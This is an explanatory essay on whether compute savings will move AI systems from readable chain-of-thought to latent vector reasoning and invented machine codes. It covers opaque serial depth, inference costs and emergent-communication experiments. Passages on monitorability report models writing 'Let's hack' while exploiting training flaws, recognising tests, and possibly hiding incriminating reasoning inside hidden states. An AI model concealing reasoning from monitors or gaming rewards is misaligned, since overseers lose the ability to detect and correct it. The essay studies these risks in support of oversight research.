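# Whether efficiency pressure will move AI systems from natural language to latent reasoning and machine-only communication

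## What does it mean for an AI system to reason or communicate without human language?

Most AI systems that people use today are large language models, which are neural networks that read and produce text. On a hard problem, a model may write pages of intermediate notes before it answers, and models that work together mostly exchange messages in English or another human language. People can read both the notes and the messages. Internally, though, a model computes with long lists of numbers, which it converts into a word, or part of one, at the end of each step. Researchers have built models that skip this conversion, either by keeping intermediate reasoning in numerical form or by passing numbers directly to another model. Some observers expect the rest of the industry to follow, because writing everything out is slow. How plausible that is depends on what the words do for the model.

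### From one token to the next

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each input token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of *layers*. Each layer recomputes every token's vector from that vector and those of the tokens before it. A token's vector at any point in the stack is called its *hidden state*. *The Latent Space*, a survey of the field (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), calls the set of all such states the model's latent space, in contrast to the "verbal space" of tokens. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. This computation, from input tokens to probabilities, is one *forward pass*. Software then picks a token based on the probabilities and adds it to the end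 of the text, and the next pass begins.

To avoid recomputing the whole text for every new token, the software keeps a *key-value cache*, which stores the vectors from each layer that will be needed to process later tokens. When the model processes a new token at layer 20, it can use what layer 20 stored for every earlier token, but not what layer 40 stored.

In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of mostly human text. In *reinforcement learning*, it attempts tasks, and training makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely. When a model writes notes before answering, the reward usually depends on the final answer, so training improves the notes only to the extent that they help produce a good answer.

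Suppose a school buys 23 boxes of 17 pencils, gives 48 pencils to its teachers and divides the rest equally among 7 classes. How many pencils does each class get?

To compute (23 × 17 − 48) ÷ 7, a model that writes out its steps first produces "23 × 17 = 391". This text becomes part of the input, so the next forward pass has 391 available from the bottom layer. The model then writes "391 − 48 = 343" and "343 ÷ 7 = 49", and answers 49. Researchers call this intermediate text a *chain of thought*.

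A model that answers immediately has to produce "49" as its next token. In a single pass through its layers, it must compute the product first, the subtraction in higher layers, and the division in layers above those. A large model can probably manage three steps, but it would run out of layers if there were three hundred, each depending on the one before. *Latent reasoning* is this kind of computation, which stays in hidden states and never appears as text. Every language model does some of it.

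### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

That limit is central to an argument in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025), whose co-authors come from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several safety institutes. In the *transformer*, the design behind nearly all leading language models, information moves up through the layers and across from earlier tokens to later ones. It moves from a late layer back to an early one only when the model writes a token and reads it again. The key-value cache does not change this, because it carries information across tokens but never down the layers. Any long enough series of dependent steps must therefore go through the written text at some point. *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario of AI development, compares the model to a person with short-term memory loss who has to keep writing thoughts down on paper.

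*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) made the argument exact by defining a model's *opaque serial depth*. The paper treats the model as a circuit of elementary operations, each of which combines at most two numbers. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain in which each operation must wait for the one before, measured between points that a person can read, such as tokens. Adding four numbers takes two rounds, because two pairs can be added at the same time and then their sums, and adding *n* numbers takes about log₂ *n* rounds.

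For the largest of Google's Gemma 3 models, this depth has a calculated upper bound of 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T*, where *T* is the length of the text in tokens. The bound is 11,662 for the longest text the model accepts. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps. In general, the depth of a standard transformer grows in proportion to *L*(log *T* + log *D*), where *L* is the number of layers and *D* is the size of the hidden state. If the model instead feeds its hidden state back in as the next input *N* times, and nobody can read those states, the whole expression is multiplied by *N*.

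Complexity theory gives a reason to think that some hard tasks need this depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, under widely believed conjectures, some problems that an ordinary step-by-step computer solves efficiently cannot be solved by any shallow circuit of reasonable size, including planning in a standard mathematical model of decision-making. But the theory describes what happens as problems grow and does not determine how much a particular model can do in one pass, so researchers have to test models to find out. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete without a chain of thought at a 50% success rate. This *no-CoT time horizon* can rise as models improve.

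### A necessary text need not be an understandable one

Nothing in the argument so far requires the notes to make sense to a person. A model could write "violet" where a person would write 391. If later passes read "violet" as 391, the model would still answer that each of the school's classes gets 49 pencils, and a reward based only on the answer would be the same.

Korbak and colleagues describe an "externalized reasoning property" with two parts. For sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and by default humans can understand that chain of thought. The first part follows from the architecture, while the second depends on pretraining, which gives the model a strong tendency to use words as people do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that this tendency should last only while other training incentives are weak by comparison, and that a large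 increase in reinforcement learning could change that.

A model may write out its reasoning because it has to or only because it tends to, and Korbak and colleagues treat the second case as much less dependable. Some harmful actions need little reasoning. A model could also do the incriminating part of a long task inside its hidden states and write down only the innocent part.

### Degrees of departure

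Several forms of reasoning and communication fall between plain English and streams of vectors. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Redwood Research, provides a rule for comparing them. A written step counts as readable if the model learned its symbols from human material in pretraining and nobody has since added new symbols or altered the model to treat the old ones as a different kind of data. The table applies this rule, and its entry for learned codes extends the paper's treatment of invented tokens.

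| Departure | What changes | Effect on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| **In reasoning** | | |
| Terse text | "23×17 391, −48 343, /7 49" | None |
| Drifted text | Familiar tokens in unfamiliar uses, private jargon, mixed languages | None |
| Invented tokens | New symbols that had no meaning before training | One pass times the number of steps |
| Looped layers | The model runs the same layers several times before each token | One pass times the number of loops |
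| Vectors passed from step to step | A hidden state that may encode 391 goes back in as the next input | One pass times the number of steps |
| **In messages** | | |
| Shorthand | Clipped wording and coined names | None |
| Learned codes | New symbols whose meaning agents settle by training together | Grows with the longest chain of coded messages |
| Exchanged vectors or caches | One model reads another's internal numbers | Grows with the longest chain of exchanges |

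The two "None" entries under reasoning need explaining, because drifted text can be very hard to read. The blog post *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?* reproduces a sample from the system card, or safety report, for Anthropic's models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In a few training environments, the models' notes filled up with invented jargon, odd punctuation and emojis. One passage, about what appears to be a card puzzle, contains the string "8♥-alternative-seat-pre-chunk:-NONE". Sheffield and colleagues deliberately give such text no extra depth, because they wanted a measure that a developer can calculate before training starts, and because they suspect that garbled text will be easier to repair than reasoning that never becomes text.

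A model's written reasoning can become harder to understand, or less of the reasoning may have to be written at all. The depth figure measures only the second loss. Drift makes the text harder to understand, but all the long-range reasoning is still written down, and a patient reader might decode it. Loops reduce how much of the reasoning has to appear in the text, though the text remains good English. When a model passes vectors from step to step, it writes no text during those steps, and a thousand of them would give it a thousand times the opaque depth of a single pass. For comparison, Sheffield and colleagues found no open model with a written chain of thought whose opaque depth exceeded 17,000.

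Invented tokens are hard to classify because each one carries as little information as an ordinary word but starts with no human meaning. Sheffield and colleagues therefore group a chain of them with the vectors, though they concede that a stricter, more mechanical rule, based only on how much information each step lets through, would group it with English.

Communication between agents raises the same problems. If agents write to each other in ordinary text, a group of them has no more opaque depth than a single agent. But an outsider who knows the words can still misunderstand what the agents mean by them. *Neuralese in plain English* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes groups of ten agents playing a guessing game with six objects that had no distinguishing features. The agents began calling the objects "red" or "green", though they had no information about colour. In a follow-up, two agents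 from the same group used the same word for an object 63% of the time by the end, against 16% for agents from different groups.

### The word "neuralese"

*Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) tentatively proposed the word "neuralese" for the artificial language in which agents exchange messages. In its example, two simulated cars had to cross an intersection without seeing each other. The cars exchanged vectors, which training had shaped solely by whether the crossing succeeded. The paper translated each vector by matching it with an English phrase that would give a listener the same beliefs.

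By 2025, "neuralese" had come to describe reasoning inside a single model. *AI 2027* imagines a breakthrough called "neuralese recurrence and memory", in which a model passes its late hidden states back to its early layers, letting it reason at length without writing. *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs* found that researchers were talking past each other, some picturing endless chains of vectors and others an alien dialect made of tokens. It proposed using "neuralese" only for the vectors, not for text that has drifted from ordinary language. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* adopts this definition and sets the threshold at 10,000 heavy serial operations without a text bottleneck. Models at the time performed at most about 500 in a forward pass.

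General readers have encountered a looser sense of "neuralese". Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains the alarm over OpenAI's Astra model and defines the term as AI models reasoning "in their heads" in a form that humans cannot reliably understand. A Microsoft safety report that Baronchelli discusses uses a broader definition, which includes any AI reasoning or communication that is hidden from people or unintelligible to them. The word originally referred to a kind of signal, but these definitions depend on whether people can see and understand what the AI is doing. The older, narrower sense is more useful for asking about efficiency. It refers to reasoning or messages in a model's internal representations, which people cannot read directly. Invented tokens and text that has drifted from ordinary language have different causes and drawbacks,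 so it helps to name them separately.

### What readers use the text for

Korbak and colleagues list existing uses of the notes. Models that exploit a flaw in their training or follow a malicious instruction planted on a website often write that they are doing so, in phrases as blunt as "Let's hack", and an automated monitor that reads the notes can catch cases that a monitor of actions alone would miss. The notes can also reveal a bad motive before the model acts on it, and they show when a test has gone wrong, for instance because the model has recognised it as a test. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* adds that customers read the notes to find out why a model ignored an instruction, and developers use them to build filters against misuse. These commercial uses give a company reasons to keep readable text even if it cares little about safety.

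Korbak and colleagues thought this access was fragile, and they named the likely causes of its loss: more reinforcement learning, direct grading of the notes, indirect pressure on the notes from other training, and new architectures that reason in vectors. They recommended that developers build tests of *monitorability*, meaning how well an observer can tell from the available evidence what a model is doing or intends, publish the results with each model, and consider the scores in decisions about training and release. A company might return to an earlier version of a model if the notes had become less informative during training, or record its reasons for releasing a model with an architecture that hides them. They would accept grading the notes if it made a model much safer and only slightly harder to monitor. They do not recommend showing the notes to all users, because companies might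 then train models to write respectable-looking notes.

### The question for each departure

Whether efficiency favours machine-only reasoning has to be judged separately for each row of the table. The comparison should establish whether the change lets a system reach the same performance with less computation or in less time, counting any extra training it requires, and whether the saving is a few percent or a large multiple. Terse English and exchanged caches might both save something, but the savings could differ greatly, as could how hard each is for a person to read.

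It also matters who or what does the optimizing. A training run that rewards correct answers and penalizes length can shorten a model's written reasoning, and perhaps distort it, without anyone deciding to do so. Looped layers and fed-back vectors appear only if engineers, or AI systems doing engineers' work, choose to build them.

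## How much speed and compute could be saved by not using words?

Arguments that text is inefficient usually start with how little information a token carries. A model that chooses among 200,000 tokens conveys at most log₂ 200,000 ≈ 17.6 bits per token, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If the same model computes with vectors of 8,192 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, one vector has room for 8,192 × 16 = 131,072 bits, about 7,400 times as much. Yu and colleagues add that most words in a written solution only keep the prose coherent.

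### Room for information and information used

The figures for text and vectors are both upper limits. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Leong and colleagues, 2026) compares them. A text of *N* tokens from a vocabulary of size *V* carries at most *N* log₂ *V* bits, and ordinary prose carries far less because grammar makes many words predictable. A chain of *T* reasoning steps, with *g* vectors per step and *d* numbers per vector, carries at most *T* × *g* × *d* × *B* bits, where *B* is the number of bits in each number that later steps can rely on. If *B* = 16, the 8,192-number vector holds 131,072 bits. If noise leaves only one reliable bit per ten numbers, it holds about 820 bits, the equivalent of 47 tokens.

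Training also limits what the vectors contain. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on school arithmetic problems. When they trained the vectors only on whether the final answer was right, the model did no better than one that answered immediately, because the training signal faded after the first vector. Training the vectors to encode written steps worked much better. Accuracy was 34.9% with one vector per step and 39.1% with two, compared with 43.1% when the model wrote the steps out. In theory, one GPT-2 vector at 16 bits per number can hold almost 800 tokens, far more than a step of arithmetic needs, yet the second vector still helped. Some of that gain may have come from the extra forward pass.

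Errors also build up when a model reasons in vectors, because each vector passes small inaccuracies on to the next step. Writing "391" removes those inaccuracies by rounding the model's internal state to an exact symbol. Chen and colleagues found that the written steps became harder to recover from the vectors as the chain went on.

A model trained on ordinary text may have little information to pass on beyond the token it chooses. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) examined a method that replaces the chosen token with an average of all the token vectors, weighted by their probabilities. In the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ-32B, those weights had an average entropy of about 0.26 bits. The model usually gave one token nearly all the probability, so the average was almost identical to that token's vector.

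Bits are an imperfect measure of usefulness, too. In the pencil problem, 391 follows from 23 × 17, so it adds no information in the technical sense. Writing it down is still useful because later passes don't have to repeat the multiplication. The 7,400-fold ratio also ignores the key-value cache, which already carries thousands of numbers per token to later passes, though never from higher layers to lower ones.

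### What one step costs

A model needs a full forward pass to produce its next step, whether that step is a token or a vector. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, models the cost. The chip must read the model's parameters (its learned numbers) from memory, and it must do about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. It can do both at once, so the slower job sets the time:

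time per token = max( *pN* / *B*, 2*Nb* / *C* )

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *p* is the number of bytes per parameter, *B* is now the chip's memory bandwidth in bytes per second, *C* is its arithmetic speed in operations per second, and *b* is the number of requests it processes together.

Meta's Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters, which occupy 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. An Nvidia H100 chip reads about 3.35 terabytes a second from memory and performs about a thousand trillion operations a second. To generate one token for one user, the chip spends 4.8 milliseconds reading the parameters and 0.016 milliseconds on arithmetic, so nearly all its time goes to reading memory. It could use the same read to serve about 300 users without slowing down, which would cut the cost per token about 300-fold.

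Long chains of thought limit this sharing, because every request needs its own key-value cache. For Llama 3 8B, the cache takes about 130 kilobytes per token. A chain of 10,000 tokens therefore takes 1.3 gigabytes, and an 80-gigabyte chip has room for only about fifty such caches alongside the model. Shortening the chain can thus reduce chip time per request by a larger percentage than it reduces the number of tokens.

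Adding chips speeds up a single chain only to a point, because the chips have to exchange partial results several times in every layer, and these delays grow as more chips join. For Llama 3 70B, Erdil's simpler formula gives a best speed of about 240 tokens a second on 26 H100s. The fastest provider using Nvidia chips reached about 150. Running at top speed also costs roughly three times as much per token as running at the cheapest speed. At 240 tokens a second, a chain of 10,000 tokens takes 42 seconds, which could be shortened by taking fewer steps but not by adding more chips of the same kind.

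Skipping the step that turns vectors into words saves very little by itself. Scoring 200,000 possible tokens from a vector of 8,192 numbers takes about 1.6 billion parameters, roughly 2% of a 70-billion-parameter model. Nearly all the savings therefore have to come from using fewer reasoning steps.

### The break-even rule

If each latent step takes *r* times as much compute as a token and the number of steps falls *k*-fold, the reasoning takes *r*/*k* times as much compute as before. There is a net saving only once the compute saved this way exceeds any extra compute used in training.

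Suppose a model replaces a 1,200-token chain of thought with 300 vectors, each of which takes one ordinary pass. Then *r* = 1 and *k* = 4, and the reasoning takes a quarter of the compute it did before. If the model also writes a 100-token answer, the total falls from 1,300 passes to 400, which is 31% of the original. *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025) reports chains 2.7 to 5.5 times shorter on mathematics problems, a range that includes a *k* of 4.

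Suppose a looped model runs its layers four times before each token, and this lets it halve the chain to 600 tokens. Here *r* = 4 and *k* = 2, so the reasoning takes twice as much compute as before.

The value of *r* depends on whether time or arithmetic is scarce. Xu and Sato (2025), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, trained small models to combine a sequence of 64 operations, such as shuffles of a deck, into one. A looped model needed 6 loops for perfect accuracy, while a model that wrote its steps succeeded with 32 steps and failed with 16. The text model therefore needs 33 passes in a row, including one to read the problem, compared with 6 for the looped model. But each loop recomputes all 64 positions, for a total of 384 position-updates, while the text model processes the 64 positions once and then adds 32, for a total of 96. If an update takes the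 same amount of arithmetic in both models, the looped model needs less than a fifth as many passes but four times the arithmetic.

Xu and Sato justify counting passes by arguing that text generation leaves a chip's arithmetic units idle. That is true when the chip serves a single user. But a provider that fills its chips with hundreds of requests has little idle arithmetic capacity, so the looped model could well cost it more to run.

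### Holding several paths in one vector

Vectors could save much more on problems that involve searching many possibilities. *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) studies graph reachability, the problem of finding which of two candidate points can be reached from a starting point by following one-way arrows between points.

Take the arrows A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E, E→F and H→G, and ask whether F or G can be reached from A. A model that writes its search has to pick a branch. It might go from A to B to D, find a dead end, return to A and then try C, E and F. A model that reasons in vectors can follow both branches at once. Give each point its own vector **u** of length 1, at right angles to all the others. The model's successive continuous thoughts, which are hidden states that it feeds back to itself as input, are then:

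| Step | Points reached so far | Continuous thought |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | **u**_A |
| 1 | A, B, C | (**u**_A + **u**_B + **u**_C) / √3 |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E | (**u**_A + … + **u**_E) / √5 |
| 3 | A, B, C, D, E, F | (**u**_A + … + **u**_F) / √6 |

Finally, the model compares the last vector with the two candidates. The vector's overlap with **u**_F is 1/√6, or about 0.41, and its overlap with **u**_G is zero, so the answer is F.

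Zhu and colleagues call such a sum a *superposition*, and they constructed a two-layer transformer that computes it. The first layer copies each arrow's start and end points into the vector for that arrow. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every arrow that starts at a point it already contains and adds those arrows' end points to itself. A filter then deletes faint traces of other points and weights the remaining points equally.

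They prove that this transformer solves the problem in *D* steps, where *D* is the graph's diameter, the greatest number of arrows on a shortest route between two points. The best known method for a fixed-depth transformer that writes text takes on the order of *n*² steps for *n* points. If every point led to three new ones for five levels, the search would cover 363 points beyond the start, and the vector method would need five steps.

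The theorem assumes that every point has its own token and that all the token vectors are at right angles, so a vector must have at least as many numbers as the vocabulary has tokens. A model with 8,192 numbers per vector and 200,000 tokens cannot meet this condition exactly. No encoding would let it represent every possible set of tokens, because that takes 200,000 bits and the vector holds only 131,072, at 16 bits per number. Smaller sets need far less space, and any 50 of the 200,000 tokens can be specified in about 670 bits. The theorem also assumes that exactly one of the two candidates is reachable. Its proof sets the model's parameters by hand, which leaves open whether training would find them.

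It also does not prove that text needs *n*² steps. In *Reasoning about Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) later proved that the number of written tokens must grow at least in proportion to the number of arrows if an idealized model can carry only a fixed amount of information past any point in its text. Zhu and colleagues' transformer does not have this limit because it is as wide as its vocabulary, so the two results together do not prove that vectors beat text. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, Xu and Sato do prove a gap between vectors and text when the number of steps grows much more slowly than the size of the problem.

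In small models, training can produce something like the construction. Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer model from scratch on graph problems with three or four steps. Using continuous thoughts, it was almost always right. A 12-layer model that wrote out its steps was right 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The continuous-thought vectors overlapped most with the points at the edge of the search, as expected if the model searches in parallel. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) offers a mathematical explanation. When a simplified two-layer model is trained, its preference for following any particular arrow stays bounded, so it keeps several paths open.

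Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found much less of this advantage in models that had already learned ordinary language. They fine-tuned four such models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, to use continuous thoughts on a similar task. Removing the thoughts lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point, because the models had learned to work out the answer while reading the question. In a two-layer model trained from scratch, removing them lowered accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%. Wider vectors helped these from-scratch models considerably more than extra layers did. The advantage therefore exists, but the evidence for it comes from tiny models built for one task, whereas any commercial model would start from pretraining on text.

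### Problems with a long chain of dependent steps

Superposition lets a model try many branches without extra computation, but it does not shorten the path the model has to follow. In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026), a looped model needed at least as many loops as there were arrows on the route, and with one loop fewer its accuracy dropped to chance.

Xu and Sato describe the general pattern by drawing a calculation as a network of operations. Written reasoning can handle the operations one at a time, so the number of steps grows with the *size* of the network. Vectors can handle all the operations at one level together, so the number of steps grows with the network's *depth*. The pencil problem has three operations, each depending on the previous result, so its size and depth are both 3 and superposition saves no steps. If a head office had to do the same calculation for 100 schools,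 the size would be 300 and the depth still 3. However, the guarantee for vectors assumes that the model grows with the number of operations, so each pass takes more compute, and cutting the steps a hundredfold would not cut the total compute a hundredfold.

Text has its own advantage when randomness helps. Each token can be drawn at random, so a chain of thought can carry out a randomized procedure, such as estimating how many solutions a puzzle has by testing random candidates. Xu and Sato prove, again under a standard assumption, that text can efficiently approximate some counts that vector reasoning cannot. However, their definition of vector reasoning allows no randomness between output tokens, and a designer could presumably add some.

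Many tasks people give models involve both branching search and single-path reasoning. Planning and proof search branch widely, while a long calculation, or a debugging session where each test depends on the last result, mostly follows a single path. On a single path, vectors can save time and compute only by doing several words' worth of work in each step, and shorter text can provide some of the same savings.

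### Savings that keep the words

Tomlinson and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on graph reachability and two other tasks for which they had proved a minimum length for the chain of thought. GPT-5.2's chains grew roughly in proportion to the size of the problem, as predicted, and Gemini's were longer still. The proofs and tests suggest that chains cannot shrink indefinitely, and tight length limits did cause failures. But the models often used far more tokens than the minimum, so their chains could be shortened by a constant factor, though this might make them harder to read.

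Smaller models generate tokens faster and at a lower price. In the prices Erdil cites, Llama 3 8B ran at about 400 tokens a second for 20 cents per million tokens, and the 70B version ran at 150 for 90 cents. The smaller model is less capable, but that gap closes with time. The best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less, according to *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends.

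Engineers can also produce the same text faster. In *speculative decoding*, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all in a single pass, keeping those it would have produced itself. When few users share a chip, reading the parameters takes most of the time, so checking five tokens takes little longer than generating one. Engineers can also rearrange each layer so that two of its main parts run side by side, as Google did in its PaLM models. This can halve how often the chips must wait for each other. By Erdil's formula, it would raise the top speed of a model like Llama 3 70B from about 240 to 360 tokens a second.

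Prices have been falling much faster than any one of these changes would explain. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level multiple-choice science exam cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents within 18 months. The decline slows to 4.7-fold a year once a level of performance is two years old. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the rate lower, at 5- to 10-fold a year, and attributes it to market forces as well as better hardware and algorithms. A one-time fourfold saving from vectors is worth about six and a half months of ordinary price decline at 13-fold a year, or about ten months at 5-fold.

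Such a saving matters little to a buyer who can wait half a year, but it does matter to a seller. Cheaper chips help all sellers equally, whereas a company whose model reasons at a quarter of the cost has an advantage until the others copy it. Smaller models and cheaper hardware reduce the cost of both text and vectors, so *r*/*k* stays about the same.

Shorter chains and faster decoding reduce the savings from replacing text with vectors. The developer of the model that could replace 1,200 tokens with 300 vectors could first train it to write only 600 tokens. If speculative decoding then yields 2.5 tokens for each pass of the large model, the text takes 240 passes in a row, fewer than the 300 that the vectors need. Speculative decoding would be harder to use with vectors, because a drafted vector would almost never match exactly. The vectors would still need less arithmetic, because the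 large model has to process at least 600 tokens to check the drafts. A provider whose chips are fully used could therefore still cut its cost by half or more by switching to vectors, though users would see no gain in speed.

Vectors could keep a large advantage in wide searches, where *k* grows with the problem and trimming the prose cannot offset that growth. Even so, a company can recover much of the speed by having many copies of a model explore different branches in text at the same time, because the copies share each read of the parameters. The company's hardware must still do the arithmetic and store the cache for every branch.

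The same percentage saving is also worth more as companies' computing bills grow. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. If 25% of that quarterly spending went on written reasoning, halving the cost of that reasoning would save about $5 billion a year at that rate.

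## When agents invent their own code, is it an efficient one?

Agents benefit from a shorter code only if training leads them to it. Since 2016, researchers have trained many small neural networks to invent codes, and some ended up using messages about ten times longer than necessary.

Most of these experiments use a version of the *signalling game*, which the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. One agent, the sender, sees an object and sends one or more symbols that have no meaning yet. Another agent, the receiver, reads the symbols and picks an object. If the receiver picks the right object, both agents get a reward.

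Suppose the objects are a circle and a square, and the sender can emit A or B. At first both agents act at random. In one round the sender sees the circle and emits A, and the receiver happens to pick the circle. Training then makes the sender more likely to emit A for a circle, and the receiver more likely to pick the circle when it reads A. After enough rounds, A means circle and B means square, or the reverse, since both codes earn the same reward. Researchers call the result *emergent communication*. If the sender could also emit AAAA, it would work as well as A, because the reward does not depend on message length.

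### Learning a code by trial and error

Trial and error is a slow way to build a code when both agents are untrained. If the receiver misreads a useful message, the sender gets no reward, and training then discourages that message. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) compared this method with a *differentiable* channel. Agents that used trial and error sent discrete symbols and learned only from the reward. Agents with the differentiable channel sent each other real numbers during training, so the receiver's errors could pass back through the channel and indicate how to adjust each number. After training, the software rounded every number to 0 or 1, so these agents then exchanged only bits, unlike the language models that later researchers connected through vectors.

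In one test, two agents each saw a handwritten digit and had to guess the other's. Each could send one bit per step and received four bits before its final guess. The agents learned a binary code for the digits with the differentiable channel but failed with trial and error. The task forced the successful code to be compact, since four bits allow only 16 messages and there were ten digits to tell apart.

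The differentiable channel worked well only when Foerster and colleagues added random noise to it during training. In a puzzle where agents communicated through a light switch, agents trained without noise sent messages that clustered in the middle of the range. Noise obscured small differences between messages, and the agents learned to send two well-separated values that remained distinct after rounding. Foerster and colleagues connect this to the old question of why human language is made of discrete units.

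### Human-like structure under tight limits

A code can work perfectly without resembling a human language. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) gave one agent an object and had another ask about it. The 64 objects combined four colours, four shapes and four styles, such as dotted or filled. Each agent emitted one symbol per round, and after two rounds the questioner had to report two of the object's attributes. Kottur and colleagues trained the agents on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest.

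| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Does the answerer remember round one? | Both attributes right on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 74.4% |

All three pairs of agents were perfect on the objects they had trained with. When each agent had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave every object its own pair of symbols. The filled red triangle had at least two such names, and new objects had none. When the answerer had twelve symbols, enough for one word per colour, shape and style, the agents still used them in combinations whose second symbol meant nothing without the first. The agents settled on something like words only when the answerer had four symbols and no memory of the first round. The questioner then used one symbol to ask for the colour, and the answer "1" to it always meant blue.

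This structure let the agents describe objects they had never seen. It did not save any symbols, since the messages were the same length in all three versions.

*Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (Mordatch and Abbeel, 2017) penalized agents for communicating. The agents moved around a flat simulated world with coloured landmarks. Each had a private goal, such as getting another agent to go to the green landmark, and at every moment it could emit one of 20 symbols or stay silent. Each symbol emitted reduced the reward. A second penalty favoured symbols that were already popular. If the agents had used symbol *k* in *n*ₖ of *n* cases, using it again added log(*n*ₖ / (α + *n* − 1)) to the reward, where α is a constant. This number is negative for a symbol in ordinary use, but much closer to zero for common symbols than for rare ones.

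The agents formed separate symbols for actions, landmark colours and individual agents. In a message such as "go to, green", the action came first because the listener could start moving before receiving the destination. When there was only one landmark or one possible action, the agents formed no symbol for it. Mordatch and Abbeel also tried a hard vocabulary limit of fewer than 20 symbols, but training got stuck with several concepts sharing a symbol. The softer penalty let the agents try many symbols early and drop most of them later.

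### Frequent items, long messages

In human languages, common words tend to be short. Researchers have documented this pattern, called Zipf's law of abbreviation, in 986 languages, according to *Zipf's Law of Abbreviation in a Logographic Script* (2026). But word lengths are only partly efficient, since 20 languages averaged roughly 62–67% on a scale from a random baseline to the shortest possible lengths.

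In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (2019), Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues tested whether neural networks would follow the same law. In each round, a sender network saw one of 1,000 items, whose frequencies resembled those of words. The most common item came up in 13% of rounds, and the rarest came up a thousandth as often. The sender wrote up to 30 symbols from an alphabet of 40, one of which marked the end of the message. A receiver network read the whole message and named the item. Training depended only on whether the name was right.

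The shortest possible code for this game is easy to work out. The end mark by itself is the only message of length 1, so it should stand for the commonest item. There are 39 messages of length 2, for the next 39 items, and 39² = 1,521 of length 3, which is more than enough for the remaining 960. These three groups account for 13.4%, 43.8% and 42.8% of rounds, so the average length is

0.134 × 1 + 0.438 × 2 + 0.428 × 3 ≈ 2.29 symbols.

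The agents named more than 99% of the items correctly, but their messages averaged 29.4 symbols. A sender that picked symbols at random until it hit the end mark would have averaged 21.3. The most common items got the longest messages, the reverse of the human pattern. Messages also often repeated one symbol many times. Even with an alphabet of 1,000 symbols, where one symbol and an end mark would nearly always have been enough, the average was 29.98. Chaabouni and colleagues mention a large survey of human and animal communication that found no system with this reversed pattern.

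To find the cause, they looked at untrained networks. The senders showed no preference for length and behaved like random typists, but the receivers showed a preference for long messages. These messages produced internal vectors that lay further apart than those produced by shorter codes or human words, which made the messages easier to tell apart. Length therefore helped the receiver without any disadvantage to the sender. People have shown a similar preference in experiments with artificial languages when longer words took no extra effort.

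Chaabouni and colleagues then added a charge for length. Training minimizes a *loss*, a number that is high when the receiver is wrong, and they changed it to

new loss = old loss + α × (number of symbols in the message).

With α = 0.5, the average message length fell to 7.22 symbols, and common items now had shorter messages than rare ones. English words average 3.68 letters by the same measure. A higher α brought the messages closer to the ideal but made training less reliable. With the 1,000-symbol alphabet, α = 1 gave nearly the shortest possible code, and at higher values the agents never learned to communicate.

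### Why a charge on the sender may not be enough

Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux (2020), in *LazImpa*, repeated the experiment and tested which symbols the receiver used by replacing one at a time with a random symbol and noting whether the receiver's answer changed. In the ordinary agents' messages, only 11% of the symbols affected the answer. These symbols, about three per message, came at the very end, after more than twenty symbols of padding.

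Rita and colleagues changed both agents. Training penalizes their "lazy" sender for long messages, but only once communication works. The penalty per symbol is accuracy⁴⁵ / 10, which is 0.0009 at 90% accuracy and 0.064 at 99%. Their "impatient" receiver guesses after every symbol, and training averages the loss over all the guesses. A symbol that identifies the item therefore improves more guesses the earlier it appears.

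| Code | Average length, weighted by frequency |
|---|---|
| Agents with no charge for length (Chaabouni and colleagues) | 29.4 |
| Random typing | 21.3 |
| Constant charge for length (Chaabouni and colleagues) | 7.22 |
| Lazy sender and impatient receiver (Rita and colleagues) | 3.78 |
| English words | 3.68 |
| Shortest possible code | 2.29 |

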